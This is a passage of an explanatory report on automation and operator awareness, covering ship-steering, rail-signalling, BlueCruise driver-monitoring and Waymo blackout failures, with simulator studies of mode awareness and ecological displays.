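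The transfer had also centred the rudder. Until then the helmsman had been holding it slightly to the right to keep a straight course, so the ship began turning left. When the captain ordered a lower speed, the second sailor slowed only the left propeller, because the screen controls for the two propellers were no longer linked. The right propeller kept running at its old speed for more than a minute and turned the ship further left, in front of the tanker *Alnic MC*. Ten sailors died in the collision.

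The steering worked throughout, and the control system had a record of which station held control. Someone turning the wheel at a station without control probably believes they have it, because people rarely steer from a station they know is disconnected. Designers could have made the system send a message to both stations when this happened. Machines seldom get such direct evidence of what an operator believes.

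A safe protocol for transferring control has an offer, an acceptance and a confirmation that both people can see. The crew had the steering in a backup mode that did not require these steps, so a person at one station could take control without the agreement of the person at the other. The NTSB listed that mode as a contributing factor and found that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely. But it gave the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The Navy's own investigation emphasised the crew's lack of knowledge. Some of the sailors on the bridge had come temporarily from another ship with different steering controls. That is a training failure, but it also shows that a newcomer could work out little from the screens alone.

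In 2019 the Navy announced that it would put physical throttles back on its destroyers, after sailors asked for them in surveys. Two levers side by side show at a glance whether the propellers are set to the same speed, but not who is steering, which was the first misunderstanding that morning. Surveys of sailors' preferences are also weaker evidence than a trial in which crews transfer control under pressure with each design.

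### The Cambrian Coast line, 2017

The Cambrian lines in Wales have no signals beside the track. A control computer radios each train its permission to move and its speed limit, which the driver sees on a screen in the cab. Just after 11 p.m. on 19 October 2017, this computer restarted itself, as it did 10 to 12 times a year. A restart erased its temporary speed limits, and a second computer was supposed to send them again, but that night it didn't. All seven limits were at level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming. The next morning, a train went through a 30 km/h limit at about 80 km/h.

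Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) reported in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) that a green flag on the signallers' display meant the control computer was applying a speed limit. After each restart, signallers had to compare the flags with a printed list and then click a button to let trains run again. This time all the flags were green, and the software had enabled the button, which it should not have done if the limits were missing.

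The second computer's program had three relevant parts running at the same time. One exchanged data with the control computer and another with the signallers' display. The third passed data between the other two and compared the limits in force with those the signallers had entered. The third part had stopped, probably because of a corrupted database entry. The other two kept exchanging messages with the control computer and the display every half second, so the automatic checks on those links found nothing wrong. The display still showed the flags from before the restart, much as FirstEnergy's chart pens had kept drawing the last valid measurement.

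The European specification for such systems aims for less than one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The designers had built the second computer to a lower standard and added the signallers' check to make up the difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that the computer fails to send the limits once in a million hours, and that signallers with an accurate display would miss this one time in a thousand:

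10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour

If the same fault also freezes the display, the signallers will miss the failure every time:

10⁻⁶ × 1 = 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour

The system is then a thousand times less safe than planned, and more careful signallers would make no difference.

The failure had a few outward signs. After a normal restart the flags turn red, disappear, and come back green one at a time. That night they would have come back all at once, but no procedure required the signallers to watch them. An error message probably appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked. The first three drivers over the line that morning did not report the missing speed limits, although the rules required them to know the limits from weekly notices. The fourth driver reported a fault.

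RAIB advised drivers to report such discrepancies promptly, but the causes it identified were in the design and its approval. The specification did not require the display to have its own route for data. The test meant to cover the display did not check what would happen if part of the program stopped. Network Rail, which owns the line, and the independent safety assessor both missed the gap. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had given a French version of the system permanent memory for temporary limits, but considered this unnecessary in Wales because the signallers would check the display. RAIB concluded that either a separate data route or a monitor on the part that stopped would have prevented the incident.

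At first, staff re-entered every limit by hand after a restart and sent a test train to confirm them. Later they checked the limits with a separate data logger. Since May 2022 the control computer has stored the limits in permanent memory, so they survive a restart and no longer depend on anyone reading a display correctly afterwards. This protects trains even if corruption was not the original cause. Investigators could never confirm whether it was, because staff had overwritten the logs while getting trains running again.

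In *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, a letter from the rail regulator, Stewart (2024) says tests have shown that the October 2017 failure can't happen again. But Stewart adds that testing was only a small part of the safety case, because no amount of testing can guarantee that software works. The case depends mainly on compliance with development standards. This is reasonable but not entirely reassuring, because earlier versions of the same standards applied to the original system and the project didn't fully follow them.

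### Crew error and design

Individual carelessness is a poor explanation when several trained people make the same mistake with the same equipment. Four officers missed the *Royal Majesty*'s fallback, three pilots missed HOLD, and other 777 pilots had found the autothrottle confusing. It is still easy to argue that the crew erred, because in most of these cases someone could have prevented the harm by paying more attention or knowing more.

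When several people on a crew make the same mistake with a display, the display is not necessarily at fault, because they also share training and habits. The *Royal Majesty*'s navigator had trained the second officer, so their failures to notice the letters are not independent evidence about the screen. The NTSB also found that fatigue had probably affected the Asiana crew. The display was most clearly at fault in the Cambrian case, because it showed the signallers false information and no training in how to read it would have helped.

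Changing the design is usually more dependable than retraining, because training has to reach every new officer and fades with time. But design changes often add automation, which can also fail without warning. The *Royal Majesty*'s position alarm was meant to detect bad satellite data, but it did not sound, which helped convince four officers that they were on course.

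## Crash reports and service records from road vehicles

Many newer cars film the driver's eyes, which gives the automation some evidence of what the driver is paying attention to. Nothing on the *Royal Majesty*'s bridge could detect that the officers were overlooking two short abbreviations on a screen. Cars also far outnumber ships and airliners, so researchers can count crashes across whole fleets as well as investigate them individually.

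### How a car monitors its driver

*Partial driving automation*, which the standards body SAE International calls Level 2, steers a car and controls its speed while the driver must watch the road and remain ready to act. It usually combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows behind slower traffic, with lane centring, which keeps the car between the lane markings. The driver's job is supervisory control, and the driver often has only a few seconds to notice a problem and respond.

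A *driver monitoring system* is the set of sensors and software that judges whether the driver is attentive. Some versions measure only the turning force on the steering wheel, which reveals nothing about where the driver is looking. Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways at up to 80 mph, uses a camera in its hands-free mode. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how it works in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E:

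1. A camera on top of the steering column films the driver's face, and software estimates the direction of gaze from the eyes and head.
2. The software assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the centre screen, the instrument panel, a side window or the footwell. Only the windscreen counts as attentive.
3. A timer starts when the gaze leaves the windscreen. After 5 seconds the car displays a warning and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, where the warning appears, the chime waits another 3 seconds.
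4. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel. It then brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop.
5. A look at the windscreen normally resets the timer to zero, even if it lasts only 0.2 seconds.

The camera system measures where the eyes point. Ford did not design it to detect drowsiness or alcohol.

### Two crashes without braking

The NTSB investigated two crashes, eight days apart, in which a Mach-E in hands-free mode hit stationary cars at night.

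| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in a work zone |
| What the Ford hit | A Honda stopped in the centre lane | A Hyundai stopped in the left lane behind a disabled Toyota |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |
| Braking or evasive steering before impact, by driver or car | None | None |
| Distraction alerts in the last 30 seconds | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
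| Recorded gaze in the last 5 seconds | 4 seconds on the centre screen, 1 on the windscreen | 5 seconds on the windscreen |
| The system's assessment of the driver | Attentive | Attentive |

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station, which the centre screen would have displayed. The road was straight and lit, and he had a clear view of the Honda's position from 1,300 feet away, about 12 seconds at his speed. A driver ahead of him had seen the Honda and changed lanes. The San Antonio driver told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

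The car stored his gaze five times a second for the last 5 seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Gaze | Duration | Timer at the end of the glance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen | 1.4 s | At least 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 0 |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 0 |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | 0 |

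(One passage of the NTSB's report puts the total time on the road at no more than 0.4 seconds, but the glances it lists elsewhere add up to 1 second.)

A glance of 0.2 or 0.4 seconds is long enough to reset the timer, but probably too short to recognise a stopped car that the driver doesn't expect. The NTSB cites laboratory studies in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. When half of the clips contained a hazard, younger viewers needed about a quarter of a second to reach 80% accuracy, and older viewers nearly half a second. When only 1% of the clips contained one, which is still more often than drivers encounter a stationary car in the middle of a quiet highway, viewers missed the hazard 57% of the time.

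The automation did not react to the stopped cars either. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control ignores any vehicle its sensors have never registered as moving, because signs and bridges can look like stopped cars and cause needless braking. The owner's manual did not mention this. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, can act at higher speeds but requires high confidence from the camera and radar together. In Philadelphia the car registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where braking requires 5. Ford told investigators it would not expect current systems of this type to react under such conditions.

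The software classed the San Antonio driver as attentive when he had barely looked at the road. He may have been relying on the car to handle a hazard that its cruise control was designed to ignore. The NTSB blamed his distraction on overreliance on the automation. He declined to be interviewed, so the agency inferred this from his glances, the earlier alerts and his familiarity with the car.

### Glances that reset the timer

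A driver could keep resetting the timer indefinitely without meaning to. Suppose someone reading a list of restaurants on the centre screen repeatedly looks at it for 1.8 seconds and then at the road for 0.2 seconds. The timer never gets past 1.8 seconds, so the 5-second alert never sounds, even though the driver spends 54 seconds of every minute looking away. If each look at the screen lasted 4.8 seconds, with the same 0.2-second glances at the road, the driver would look away for nearly 58 seconds of every minute, still without an alert.

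A cumulative measure adds the glances together. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, requires one for its top ratings. The system must detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30, and only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. The restaurant reader accumulates 1.8 seconds away in each 2-second cycle:

after 5 cycles (10 seconds): 5 × 1.8 = 9 seconds away

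after 1 more second on the screen: 9 + 1 = 10 seconds away

The alert would therefore sound after 11 seconds. Euro NCAP also wants a warning after a single look of 3 seconds, while Ford's threshold is 5 seconds.

It is less clear that the cumulative rule would have saved anyone in San Antonio. If the driver looked at the road for 2 seconds after the alert 8 seconds before impact, the count would have restarted and reached at most 5 before the crash. The 3-second limit might have helped more. The driver had been looking away for 5 or 8 seconds when that alert sounded, so a 3-second limit would have moved it to 10 or 13 seconds before impact, around the time the Honda came into view. But he would still have had to keep looking at the road, and the two alerts he got had no lasting effect.

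The cumulative rule also needs exceptions. If every mirror check counted as looking away, a careful driver in heavy traffic could set off the alarm and might learn to ignore it.

### A phone in the line of sight

In Philadelphia, the system recorded the driver's gaze on the windscreen for all of the last 5 seconds before impact. The camera also saved one still image from 2 seconds before impact. It shows her facing forward with her eyes open, forearms against the wheel and left hand holding a dark object with rounded corners, probably a phone.

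In November 2024 the NTSB's investigators tested whether the system could misclassify looking at a phone as looking at the road. They put a volunteer in a parked Mach-E at a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan, and matched his posture to the image. They placed markers on the windscreen, just below it and on top of the steering wheel. The volunteer looked at each marker in turn, and the investigators noted which zone the software assigned to his gaze. The camera's estimate of gaze can be off by up to 4.1 degrees, or about 2.6 inches at the bottom of the windscreen, so they kept the markers at least that far from the edge of the zone.

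| Where the volunteer looked | No phone | Phone held horizontally | Phone held vertically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windscreen, left or right | Windscreen | Windscreen | Windscreen |
| Below the windscreen, right | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments |
| Below the windscreen, left | Instruments | Alternated between instruments and windscreen | Instruments |
| Top of the steering wheel | Instruments | Hidden by the phone | Hidden by the phone |
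| The phone | | **Windscreen** | **Windscreen** |

The software mostly got the markers right, but it mistook looking at the phone for looking at the road, and vice versa. The camera on the steering column captures the driver's face but not the space between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. A phone held there is in almost the same direction as the road, so the driver's eyes point almost the same way when looking at either.

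The test used one volunteer, three inches taller than the driver, in one parked car. It shows that the system can make this mistake, but not how often it does so on the road. It also doesn't prove that the driver was reading her phone. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, but investigators never got access to the phone itself, which might have shown other activity.

Euro NCAP's tests require a system to detect a phone held near the top of the wheel. A camera mounted higher up could look for the phone, and software could check whether the driver's eyes move with the traffic. Neither would detect a driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else.

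### Alcohol, speed and Ford's reply

The Philadelphia driver was drunk. The NTSB used a hospital test taken three and a half hours after the crash to estimate that her blood alcohol had been 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre when she crashed, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. She may also have been affected by cannabis. The car was travelling about 27 mph over the limit. At 45 mph she would have had a clear view of the stopped cars for up to 8 seconds instead of 5, although another car swerved out of her lane shortly before the crash and may have blocked her view for part of that time.

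In the San Antonio case, by contrast, police evaluated the Ford driver at the scene and found no signs of intoxication. The Honda driver had a blood alcohol level of about 0.3, which may explain why he had stopped in a traffic lane, but not why the Ford driver failed to see him.

Ford said, as quoted by CarPro, that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol was "a key factor in these incidents". The first point doesn't answer the NTSB's main criticism, that the monitoring system failed to detect distracted drivers while working as designed. The second is fair for Philadelphia, but in San Antonio the impaired driver was not the one using BlueCruise. CBT News reports that the board thought both crashes would have happened even with an updated version of the software, so a newer version of BlueCruise may not solve the problem.

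The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause in both cases. It asked Ford to warn drivers when their glances away from the road add up, detect when they are looking at a phone instead of the road, and alert them sooner. Drivers can switch off automatic emergency braking, so the NTSB also asked Ford to keep it on whenever BlueCruise is active. It also asked Ford to tighten the speed control, which lets drivers set a speed up to 20 mph above the limit. Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration".

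### Crash rates and drivers' habits

To find out whether partial automation makes driving more or less dangerous, researchers need to compare many cars, including those that never crash.

The NTSB describes a 2024 study by Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Cicchino compared the crash rates of Nissan and BMW models that had partial automation with those of the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. She found no lower crash rate with partial automation after allowing for differences such as headlight quality, and concluded that partial automation is mainly a convenience.

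This study is better evidence about overall safety than any crash report, but it averages over all of a car's driving. Suppose only 10% of a car's crashes would happen on trips where the driver uses the automation. If the automation halves those crashes, the car's total falls by 5%, and if it doubles them, the total rises by 10%. Differences between drivers could easily hide either change. The study seems to rule out a large benefit, but not a small benefit or a small harm. It also covered model years 2013 to 2019, before BlueCruise existed.

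Insurance claims can extend such comparisons to minor crashes that the police never record. However, insurers usually know what equipment a car has but not whether the driver was using it at the time, so these comparisons understate the equipment's effect in the same way.

*Naturalistic driving studies* record drivers' behaviour more directly, using cameras and recorders in cars that people drive as they normally would, often for weeks. Several of the studies that the NTSB reviews found that drivers used phones and screens more when partial automation was on, and looked away from the road for longer at a time. In one study, drivers whose cars required hands on the wheel got a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. Another found that a manufacturer's later system, which could steer for longer without interruption, led to considerably more distraction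 than its earlier one. This fits Bainbridge's argument that better automation leaves the operator with a harder job.

Studies that record ordinary driving can show how common a habit is when nothing goes wrong, but they usually include too few drivers to support strong conclusions about crashes. Drivers also choose when to switch the automation on. If they mostly do so on quiet, straight roads, where they would look around more anyway, the road accounts for some of the difference in how much they look around with automation on and off.

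The cameras also can't record what drivers believe about their cars. An IIHS survey asked owners of systems from three manufacturers whether they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. Between 12% and 52% said they were, depending on the manufacturer, although none of the systems was self-driving. Those who were more comfortable also reported doing more things other than driving. This suggests that the wrong mental model matters in practice, although a survey can't establish whether the comfort or the behavior came first.

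### Gaps in the federal crash reports

Since July 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which partial automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. A crash qualifies if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian is involved.

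By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total. Ford had reported 35, and nine manufacturers had reported fewer than 10 each. Manufacturers can report only the crashes they know about, so these numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the systems. Tesla's cars often send crash data to the company automatically, and 83% of its reports came from that data. Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB.

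Suppose two manufacturers each have 100 reportable crashes. One gets automatic notice of 90, while the other depends on complaints and news stories and learns of 10. In the database, the first would look nine times as dangerous.

Tesla's total may also reflect how many of its drivers use the system and how well it works, but the NTSB thinks the gap is too large for differences in the systems alone to explain. Partial automation is common elsewhere too, with lane centring on 54% of 2023 models from nine other large manufacturers. Even a complete count would not give a crash rate, because manufacturers don't have to report how many miles people drive with the automation on. The NTSB asked for those figures in 2017 and has not received them.

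Individual reports can also lack detail, since no US rule requires cars to record what partial automation was doing. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored the forward camera's images and the state of BlueCruise recorded nothing about the crash. In Philadelphia, the module kept only the last 2 seconds, too little to show when the car ahead had swerved. Investigators needed Ford's help to establish that BlueCruise was on. NHTSA had planned to consider a rule on recording such data but dropped the plan in 2025. The European Union requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash.

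The federal database is therefore useful for finding crashes that deserve a closer look and types of failure that keep recurring, but it can't show which system is safest.

### The San Francisco blackout

Driverless taxis still depend on people. In *remote assistance*, a person elsewhere gives a vehicle advice or confirmation when it sends a request. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in San Francisco and other US cities, uses it when a car's software cannot determine with confidence how to proceed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the remote assistant does not take control of the car.

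On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation, and the backlog left cars waiting in the road. The Voice of San Francisco reports that a Waymo manager later told city supervisors that the early part of the blackout had gone fairly smoothly and that the difficulties grew as it continued into the evening.

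The San Francisco County Transportation Authority says that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo eventually suspended its service. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles.

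A small shortage of remote staff is enough to cause long delays. As a hypothetical example, with figures that are not Waymo's, suppose 30 requests arrive every minute and the staff can answer 20:

growth of the queue = 30 − 20 = 10 requests a minute

queue after 15 minutes = 10 × 15 = 150 requests

wait for the next car to ask = 150 / 20 = 7.5 minutes

A car that would normally pause for a few seconds now blocks a junction for seven and a half minutes. If requests then drop to 10 a minute, the queue takes another 15 minutes to clear. The answers also get less useful as the wait grows, because the traffic has moved on by the time anyone looks at the request.

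Having cars request confirmation before a risky action is sensible when requests are rare and unrelated, because a few assistants can then serve a large fleet. But a blackout makes hundreds of cars send the same request at once. The safety calculation for the Cambrian line had a similar weakness.

Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That distinction is hard to maintain, because the cars' software generated the requests and determined where the cars waited for an answer. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays longer than the staff shortage would explain. He also points out that some stalled cars were blocking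 others, so the order in which assistants freed them would have mattered. In a first-come, first-served queue, the car at the front of a jam might be the last to get help.

### Waymo's changes and the regulators' response

Within days of the outage, Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. By March 2026 the company could send a message to the whole fleet during an outage. Cars at dark signals then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo manager said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

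A fleet-wide message is a better remedy than hiring more assistants. In the hypothetical queue, a message that made half of the requests unnecessary would leave 15 a minute, which the same staff could answer without a backlog. But it deals with only one cause, which Waymo now knows about, and an earthquake or a flood could make every car request help at once for another reason. Smith notes that if a power cut took down the mobile network, the cars might get no remote assistance at all, and a fleet-wide message would presumably not reach them either.

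The next large disruption came on 4 July 2026, when Waymo cars contributed to gridlock after the city's fireworks. According to *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules* (ABC7 News, 2026), Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary that manual overrides for public safety staff had reportedly not worked as designed. He asked for state standards and for proof that driverless fleets could handle large incidents. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the state's utilities commission nevertheless approved Waymo's expansion to the rest of the Bay Area and other parts of California in August.

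In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" there (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The order followed incidents in which cars drove through construction zones. Waymo then paused freeway driving throughout the US, which it had offered in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

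No regulator seems to have published a test of the new outage message. A fairly simple test could simulate a blackout across the whole fleet, limit the number of assistants, and measure how long cars wait and where they stop. Repeating it with the mobile network down would show what the cars do when nobody can answer. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Koopman wants regulators to go further and require proof that the fleet could cope with an earthquake.

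## Simulator experiments on displays that show what automation is doing

For the San Antonio crash, investigators had only the driver's last five seconds of gaze data. In a simulator, researchers can record every glance, give each crew the same fault, and change a display while keeping the rest of the task the same. They can test whether operators see what a display shows, and whether seeing it changes what they do. However, people in a simulator expect something to go wrong, and experiments with licensed operators tend to be small.

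### Where airline pilots look

A modern airliner shows the modes of its autopilot and autothrottle as short labels, such as HOLD, on each pilot's main flight display. Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens studied how pilots monitor these labels in an experiment published in 2007. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the set-up. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots from two US airlines, half of them captains, each made an hour-long simulator flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles while equipment tracked their eyes. An experimenter acted as the second pilot.

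Sarter (2024) reports in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* that the pilots looked at the mode labels only 2.5% of the time. They preferred to look at what the aircraft was doing, such as its speed and altitude. A glance at the labels lasted 0.4 seconds on average, compared with 0.6 for other parts of the same display. These figures work out to about one glance at the labels every 16 seconds.

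The researchers displayed a mode label that was wrong for the situation three times during the flight, without changing how the aircraft flew. Each time, 10 to 12 of the 20 pilots looked at the label. Only one pilot, on one occasion, realised it was wrong. Missing the error is partly excusable, because the aircraft was still flying correctly and nothing was amiss in its speed or altitude.

In another event, which did have consequences, the pilots entered a new cruising altitude and the autopilot switched to a mode called VNAV ALT. In this mode the aircraft will not start its descent at the planned point unless the pilot takes an extra step. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that four of the 20 pilots corrected the mode in time. Many of the pilots were surprised when the aircraft failed to descend. Nine had looked at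 the mode label and done nothing, so the other seven apparently never looked at it. A brighter label might have helped those seven, but it would have done little for the nine, who perceived the label without projecting what the aircraft would do next.

A 2006 experiment by Björklund and colleagues provides the clearest figures in Sarter's review on how often mode changes go unchecked. Professional pilots flew from Amsterdam to London in a Boeing 737 simulator, and the modes changed 418 times over twelve flights. Pilots looked at the mode label within 10 seconds in 47% of cases and within 10 to 20 seconds in another 13%. They never checked the remaining 40%. It made no significant difference whether the pilot or the automation had caused the change.

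The 40% miss rate is for individual pilots, and crews probably miss fewer changes. The pilot flying missed 44% of the changes and the pilot monitoring missed 35%. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 15% of the changes (0.44 × 0.35). The real figure could be higher, because the same distraction often occupies both pilots.

Pilots who concentrate on the aircraft's behaviour can still miss the effects of the wrong autopilot mode. *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 2007) describes an experiment in which airline pilots flew landing approaches on autopilot in a mode that holds a set descent angle. On one approach, an experimenter secretly triggered the vertical speed mode instead, and the aircraft descended too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots did not notice until the aircraft was well off its path.

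Eye-tracking can mislead researchers about what pilots notice. Pilots' minds can wander while their eyes rest on a display, and they can also pick up a change in speed from the corner of an eye. Mumaw and Billman therefore recommend testing whether pilots take the right action and, separately, whether they know what each mode does.

### Displays that draw physical constraints

If a label is hard to interpret, designers can instead draw the process so that a fault looks wrong. *Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) sets out a method for doing this, motivated by the problem of unanticipated events. Designers usually choose a set of faults and display what an operator needs to diagnose each one. This inevitably leaves out the faults nobody has thought of, which Vicente and Rasmussen consider the main cause of life-threatening accidents.

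Their alternative is to display *constraints*, which are relationships between measurements that hold whenever the plant is working properly. A fault breaks at least one constraint, even if no designer foresaw it. To find the constraints, designers describe the plant at several levels, which together form an *abstraction hierarchy*. Process plants usually need five. For a tank that supplies hot water, they might be:

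| Level | What it describes | The hot water tank |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Supply 2 kg of water a second at 40 °C |
| Abstract function | Flows of mass and energy | In steady operation, water in equals water out and heat in equals heat out |
| Generalised function | The basic processes | Pumping, storing, heating |
| Physical function | Components and their connections | A pump, an inlet valve, a 300 kW heater |
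| Physical form | Appearance and location | The heater is under the tank |

The level above an item explains why it is there, and the level below explains how the plant achieves it. An ordinary control-room diagram of pipes, pumps and valves mostly shows the physical function level, so operators have to calculate the heat balance themselves.

Suppose the tank's water enters at 10 °C. Each kilogram needs about 4.2 kilojoules of heat for every degree, so at 40 °C the water should carry away:

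2 × 4.2 × (40 − 10) ≈ 250 kW

The heater's meter reads 250 kW, but the water is leaving at a steady 34 °C. It is carrying away only:

2 × 4.2 × (34 − 10) ≈ 200 kW

The missing 50 kW means something is wrong, even if a low-temperature alarm set at 30 °C hasn't sounded. The heater may be delivering less than its meter indicates, the tank may be losing heat, or more cold water may be flowing through than the meters show. An ecological display might draw heat in and heat out as two bars joined at their tops by a line, which slopes when the two differ. The operator can see the slope without doing arithmetic or having met the fault before.

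Vicente and Rasmussen wanted displays to let people work in the easiest way the task allows. Operators handle routine work with practised skill and respond to familiar cues with known rules. They reason from their knowledge of the plant only when skill and rules fail. Operators can treat the sloping line as a simple cue and use the measurements behind it when they need to work out the cause.

The mass balance missing at Milford Haven is a constraint of this kind. A heat balance might also have revealed the unexpected reaction at Moerdijk, but only with more temperature sensors than the reactor had. Displays designed this way can't show that a constraint is broken unless the plant measures both sides of it.

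### Testing ecological displays on a small plant and a large one

The longest test of the idea used DURESS II, a computer simulation of two heated water tanks. In the mid-1990s, Klaus Christoffersen, Christopher Hunter and Kim Vicente had six people operate it almost every working day for six months. Three used a display that showed only the physical components, and three used an ecological display that also showed mass and energy balances. On ordinary trials, the two groups were about equally fast on average, but the group with the physical display was less consistent. The ecological group was better at diagnosing faults.

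Six months is long enough to rule out novelty as the only source of the benefit. But with three people per group, one unusually able participant could account for much of any difference between the groups. The researchers also found that not everyone with the ecological display came to understand the process deeply. Some learned to react to the shapes without thinking about what they represented.

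A nuclear plant is far larger than two tanks. At the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested ecological displays with six licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a 1,200-megawatt boiling water reactor. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator, and the displays covered only the turbine operator's side of the plant. The researchers compared three versions:

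- *Traditional*: computer screens that copied the original control-room panels.
- *Advanced*: the same diagrams with small trend graphs and some combined graphics.
- *Ecological*: displays based on Vicente and Rasmussen's method.

Each crew went through six scenarios. Plant procedures covered the disturbance in only three of them. A process expert watched and awarded points for actions that experts had agreed on beforehand. The scoring separated the operator's monitoring before the first alarm from the operator's handling of the disturbance after it.

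| | Before the first alarm | After the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures cover the disturbance | No advantage | No advantage |
| Procedures do not cover it | Ecological displays clearly better | No advantage |

The benefit appeared only in monitoring for unanticipated events, which partly supports the method's central promise. Lau and colleagues had expected the biggest advantage in scenarios that required problem-solving, much of which presumably happened after the alarm. They may not have found it because all three versions had the same alarm displays, which could have directed every operator to the right part of the plant once an alarm sounded.

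The experiment was also small. With six scenarios and six combinations of display and scenario type, each operator met only one unanticipated disturbance with each display. The expert who scored the operators could presumably see which display was in use. The evidence is still unusually relevant, because licensed operators worked on a simulated copy of their own plant, and because an alarm system cannot correct a failure to notice a fault before the alarm.

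### Three nuclear experiments on transparency

Ecological displays show the state of the plant, but operators also need to know what the automation is doing to it. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope simulators. The experiments concerned transparency, which here means letting operators see what the automation is doing.

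In two of the experiments, the researchers made the activity of small automatic devices easier to see. An *interlock* blocks an unsafe action. A *controller* keeps a variable such as temperature at its set value. *Limitations* and *protections* intervene to keep values within operating or safety limits, and a *program* switches a group of components on or off in sequence. Each device affects only a small part of the plant, but a crew that doesn't know an interlock is active may wonder why a pump won't start. Performance improved when the displays showed this activity, which appeared to confirm the expected benefits.

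In the remaining experiment, automation took over the crew's procedures and ran the plant. Its displays were separate from those for the process. Transparency did not bring the same benefits as in the other experiments.

Skraaning and colleagues later wrote that a 2009 Halden experiment, apparently this one, showed that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. This makes sense, because an active interlock is a single fact that the operator can use immediately, whereas a system that runs a whole plant produces a continuous stream of goals, steps and reasons. The operator isn't watching the reactor while reading about them.

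The 2009 result may have other explanations. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* describes automation that took the reactor from a cold start to 50% power and needed the operators' help when equipment failed. The operators had never worked with anything like it. The researchers also varied staffing, overview displays and the complexity of the scenarios. Compared with the two successful experiments, the automation was more powerful, less familiar, and explained on separate screens. Any of these differences could have removed the benefit. Giving crews the same procedure automation, with its next steps drawn either on the process diagrams or on a separate screen, would directly test whether the location of the information matters.

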